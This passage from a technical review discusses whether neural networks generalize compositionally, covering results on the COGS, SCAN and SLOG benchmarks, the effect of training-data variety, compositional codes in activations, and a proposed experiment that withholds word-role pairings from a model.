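| LeAR, a system that builds trees | 99 | 93 |
| AM parser, a system that builds trees | 100 | 78 |

BART and T5 are encoder-decoder transformers that were pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text before training on COGS. The encoder processes the sentence, and the decoder generates the output.

Yao and Koller also had BART and T5 label each word with its part of speech, which requires no logic. Both again scored 0 percent on sentences with the new subjects, so their earlier zeros do not mean that logical forms were too hard. A method that gave each word its most common label, regardless of the rest of the sentence, scored 92 percent. In "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", T5 labeled "on" as a verb. It seems to have reproduced a familiar sequence of labels, in which a verb follows the first noun.

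### Networks trained only on the test

*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) still lists both tests among its standard benchmarks. Many systems now do well on them, but often with special help. According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025), training transformers on many small learning problems raises their scores above 70 percent on the hardest parts. Other methods reach nearly 100 percent by generating extra training data or changing the architecture, but nobody has shown that these methods work beyond such tests.

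An ordinary transformer can also improve a great deal if its training data is more varied. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, suspected that structural generalization looked hard because COGS has about 400 nouns but only three ways of building a noun phrase. They added other kinds of noun phrase to the training set, never including the tested one as a subject. Each row below keeps the additions above it:

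| Added to the training sentences | "The cake on the table" as subject (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 |
| Subjects like "a dog eating a bone" | 6.2 |
| Objects of the same kind | 16.8 |
| Adjectives | 26.0 |
| Relative clauses | 55.4 |
| Plurals | 69.3 |
| More verb tenses | 73.3 |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4 |

The amount of text doesn't explain the rise, because the network in the top row was trained on 60 percent more sentences than the original COGS contains and scored no better. The verb tenses served as a check because they add variety but no new noun phrases, and the gain of 4 points is well within the variation between runs.

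Moisio and colleagues found the same pattern in 120 versions of SCAN. Networks trained with little variety scored roughly 0 to 3 percent on a new verb, a new kind of verb phrase or a new way of combining verb phrases, but those trained with a lot of variety scored between 60 and 90 percent on all three. Because the total size of the training set hardly changed, adding the wrong kind of variety lowered accuracy. Accuracy on "jump" was 93 percent with 90 extra verbs, but fell to 76 percent when the training set also had 90 extra kinds of verb phrase, probably because each verb then occurred less often.

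Results on SLOG, a successor to COGS with more structural tests, were weaker. Changes to the data raised the average score from 27.7 to 47.7 percent, and some cases barely improved. Part of the difficulty was the output format. In questions like "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", the network has to put a question mark in the recipient's place. When the output listed its terms in the same order as the words in the question, networks wrote the question mark more than once in 63 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent when the jacket's term came earlier. A low score can therefore reflect trouble writing the answer as well as trouble processing the sentence.

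Researchers also dispute whether the structural test is fair. Geiger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a training set is fair only if it includes every operation applied to every form of input that the operation will have to handle. COGS fails that standard because nothing in its training set indicates that "the cake on the table" can be a subject. Moisio and colleagues reply that people easily understand a long subject with a structure they have never met, so it is reasonable to expect the same of a network. But people have met a vast variety of other subjects, which the original COGS lacks. Moisio and colleagues' own results suggest that a score of zero on the original test reflects the training data more than the abilities of transformers.

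### Pretrained models

A pretrained model has almost certainly read sentences like "The cake on the table burned", so COGS does not test new combinations in the same sense. According to Moisio and colleagues, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) found that pretrained models had no trouble with subjects like "the cake on the table". Prior exposure can't fully explain this result, since BART and T5 must have read such sentences too and still scored zero.

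Invented words give the experimenter more control. *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?* (2023) taught pretrained models new words in one sentence structure and tested them in others. The models generally predicted new nouns in the right positions with known verbs. With a new verb, they succeeded only when the words for its participants came in the same order as in training, and did noticeably worse when the order was reversed. The models may have learned which word comes first rather than who did what.

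Another kind of test uses new combinations of operations. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B tasks that require applying two known operations in succession, such as cropping and scaling. A task counted as solved if any of 64 attempts was right. The model solved no tasks without two-step training examples, but 33.6 percent after training on 250 of them. The successes covered 139 of 427 different pairs of operations, which the paper takes as a sign of partial generalization rather than memorized pairs. Success rates ranged from 69 percent with one outer operation to 0 with others.

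Qwen3-8B is small by current standards, so newer models may score higher. The main difficulty with the largest models is designing the test. They succeed on many tasks that look new, but without a record of their training data, nobody can tell which pairings of word and role were absent from it.

### Compositional codes without compositional behavior

McCoy and colleagues reason that a network whose activations follow a rule covering many pairings should be able to handle "hedgehog" as an object even if it has seen the word only as a subject. They find it puzzling that networks do poorly on this kind of test in many studies, including *COGS*.

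They suggest that orderly codes may form only for pairings met in training, and illustrate this with word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word. Its vectors are known for analogies like king − man + woman ≈ queen. In a toy version:

```
king     3  1
man      1  1
woman    1  4
```

King minus man plus woman gives (3, 4). Training will move the vector for "queen" close to (3, 4) if the word occurs often in the training text. But word2vec stores a separate vector for each word, and nothing forces the one for "queen" to be consistent with the others, so it stays where it started if the word never occurs. The vectors for the trained words would still form neat analogies, and a researcher who examined only those would find a compositional code that fails on new words.

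McCoy and colleagues offer this only as proof that the situation is possible, and they set aside later criticism of how well the analogies work. It is less clear that a transformer could end up in the same position. A transformer starts from the same vector for "hedgehog" in every role and computes the rest with weights it also uses for other nouns. Training on "the baby liked the cat" therefore changes how it processes "the baby liked the hedgehog". Whether the result is orderly depends on how similarly the network treats the two nouns.

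The scores of Moisio and colleagues also rule out the strongest version of the explanation, that networks can form usable codes only for pairings in their training data. If that were true, more variety in other words could not have raised accuracy on "jump" to 93 percent. The scores fit well with a weaker version, in which training pushes a network to treat one word like another only when the data are varied enough. Li and Webb's results with small networks also support the weaker version, since swapping tags worked more reliably when any token could fill either role.

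Part of the puzzle may come from comparing different networks. The orderly codes that McCoy and colleagues found were mostly in large models trained on vast amounts of text, while the failures on SCAN and COGS were mostly in small networks trained on a few sentence patterns. Nobody has shown that the large models fail on pairings absent from their training data, or that the small ones had orderly codes when they failed.

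Structured activations may also arise more easily than compositional behavior. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) found that a network with random weights preserves compositional structure in its input, so activations can be structured before any learning. How the network handles new combinations depends on the statistics of its training data. On this view, structured activations do not guarantee compositional behavior, so there is no conflict when a network has the first without the second.

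### Withholding pairings from the model

McCoy and colleagues withheld pairings only from their formula. To test their explanation, an experimenter would have to withhold the pairings from the model itself and then measure both its code and its behavior.

In the hedgehog case, a researcher could train a transformer on text in which "hedgehog" is never an object, while "badger" is equally common and fills both roles. The researcher would then fit the tensor product formula to activations for other pairings, leaving out both animals as objects, and use it to predict the activations in "The baby liked the hedgehog" and "The baby liked the badger". If the formula is accurate for the badger but not for the hedgehog, the structure it describes did not extend to the pairing missing from training. Finally, the researcher would check whether the model interprets each sentence correctly.

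A network could pass the behavioral test by elimination. In "The baby liked the hedgehog", once it has named the baby as the agent, only one noun is left for the theme. Withholding several animal nouns from the object role in training, then using two of them in one test sentence, would make guessing harder.

Moisio and colleagues trained networks that share an architecture and differ only in training data, but some score below 2 percent and others above 90 percent on the same test. They did not examine the networks' activations. Comparing how well one formula fits the activations of the successful and unsuccessful networks would show whether recoverable structure and compositional behavior improve together.

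*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) measured both recoverable structure and compositional behavior, though not with sentences or transformers. The networks learned mathematical functions, each built from up to 3 of 16 components. Given an input and a description of the function, a network had to produce the function's output. On combinations withheld from training, R² for the outputs was between 0.95 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect. A linear decoder also recovered the components from the activations, with R² between 0.90 and 0.99.

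In three of the six forms of description, the components were hard to read off linearly, with R² of 0.73, 0.56, and below zero for a description that consisted of examples. The networks therefore had to work out the components and put them into a simpler form themselves. Success also required that every component appear in training and that no group of components appear only with each other. Both the code and the behavior were good in all six cases, so the comparison can't show what the activations look like when a network fails.

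Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, used a task closer to language. They trained small transformers on an invented grammar in which one set of words accompanies the pattern BAA and another accompanies ABA. Both patterns contain two A's and a B, so telling the two sets of words apart requires recognizing the order. The networks' vectors separated A from B after 4,000 training steps, but separated the two sets only after 39,200. In a control language where both sets accompany ABA, the vectors never separated them. The researchers withheld a random tenth of the sequences from training, so the networks had probably been trained on every word in its usual position. Only the full combinations were new, as with Chalmers's passive sentences.

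### Four possible results

In the hedgehog experiment, the formula may or may not predict the activations, and the model may or may not interpret the sentence correctly. This gives four possible results:

| | Interpretation correct | Interpretation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Formula predicts the activations** | The rule extends to the new pairing | The rule extends, but the model fails to use it |
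| **Formula does not predict them** | The model reaches the answer in another way | The rule covers only pairings from training |

An accurate formula and a correct interpretation would together be the best evidence yet for a shared rule, since they would cover a pairing that was new to the model. They would not show whether the model used the predicted part of the activation. If it did, replacing hedgehog-as-object with badger-as-object, as in constituent surgery, should change the animal in the answer. Work on vision suggests that a model with an orderly code may need few examples to generalize. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) proved that if an image's vector is a sum of independent parts, such as one for color and one for shape, then two examples of each color and shape are enough for perfect generalization.

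If the formula worked but the interpretation was wrong, the fault would lie in later processing. Yao and Koller's results with BART look like this. A probe could recover the syntax of COGS sentences from the encoder's activations, but the decoder did not use it for the new structures. Giving BART the syntax as part of its input still left its score on the new subjects at 0 percent. However, their probe was a multilayer network, which might have done some of the parsing itself, and it did not test for a shared rule.

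In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained a small transformer to translate English into Japanese. In training, only direct objects had attached phrases, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam". The transformer was right 99.9 percent of the time on familiar structures but only 47 percent when the recipient had the phrase, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat". They then searched for a subset of its connections that would do better and found one that scored 91.4 percent with the rest switched off. For phrases attached to subjects, the score rose from 0 to 57 percent.

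So the trained network contained much of what it needed, but other connections interfered. The search weakens this conclusion somewhat, because it used sentences with the new structures to decide which connections to keep. Kumon and Yanaka used a method with little capacity to learn the task itself, but in logical-form tasks performance on subjects rose only from 0.1 to 12.4 percent, so the method did not always find a good subset of connections.

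A correct interpretation without an accurate formula would be the hardest result to explain. The experimenter may have chosen the wrong roles or looked at the wrong token. Or the model may rely on a shortcut, since a high score on new combinations doesn't guarantee a compositional method. Kumon and Yanaka erased syntactic information from their better subset so that no linear classifier could recover it. Accuracy fell almost to zero in most cases, but in translation the subset kept some accuracy after dependency relations were removed. They conclude that the subset partly relies on a non-syntactic solution that the network learned early in training.

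McCoy and colleagues' explanation would gain support if the formula and the model's interpretation were both wrong for the hedgehog but right for the badger. The experimenter could then replace the real activations for "hedgehog" as an object with the formula's predictions. If the model now interpreted the sentence correctly, the missing code would be the cause of the error. If it still failed, the later layers would also be unable to handle the pairing, so a better code alone would not have helped.

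Training a network to have more orderly activations is another way to look for a causal link. An and Du did this with small transformers on commands like those in SCAN. They measured how well a learned map could predict the vector for a phrase such as "jump twice" from the vectors of its parts. When they added meaningless words to the training commands, the prediction error rose and accuracy on longer commands fell from about 47 to 42 percent. A curve fitted to the results had an R² of 0.73. Penalizing this prediction error during training raised accuracy (p = 0.023).

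But the size of the error may have little to do with composition. An and Du defined the vector for "jump twice" as the average of the vectors at its two words. In the version they used for training, the map receives both vectors, so it could reach zero error just by averaging them, whatever the network had learned. The penalty may have helped for some other reason, such as keeping the activations small. A fairer test would repeat the experiment with a vector the network computes for the whole phrase, such as the activation at its last word.
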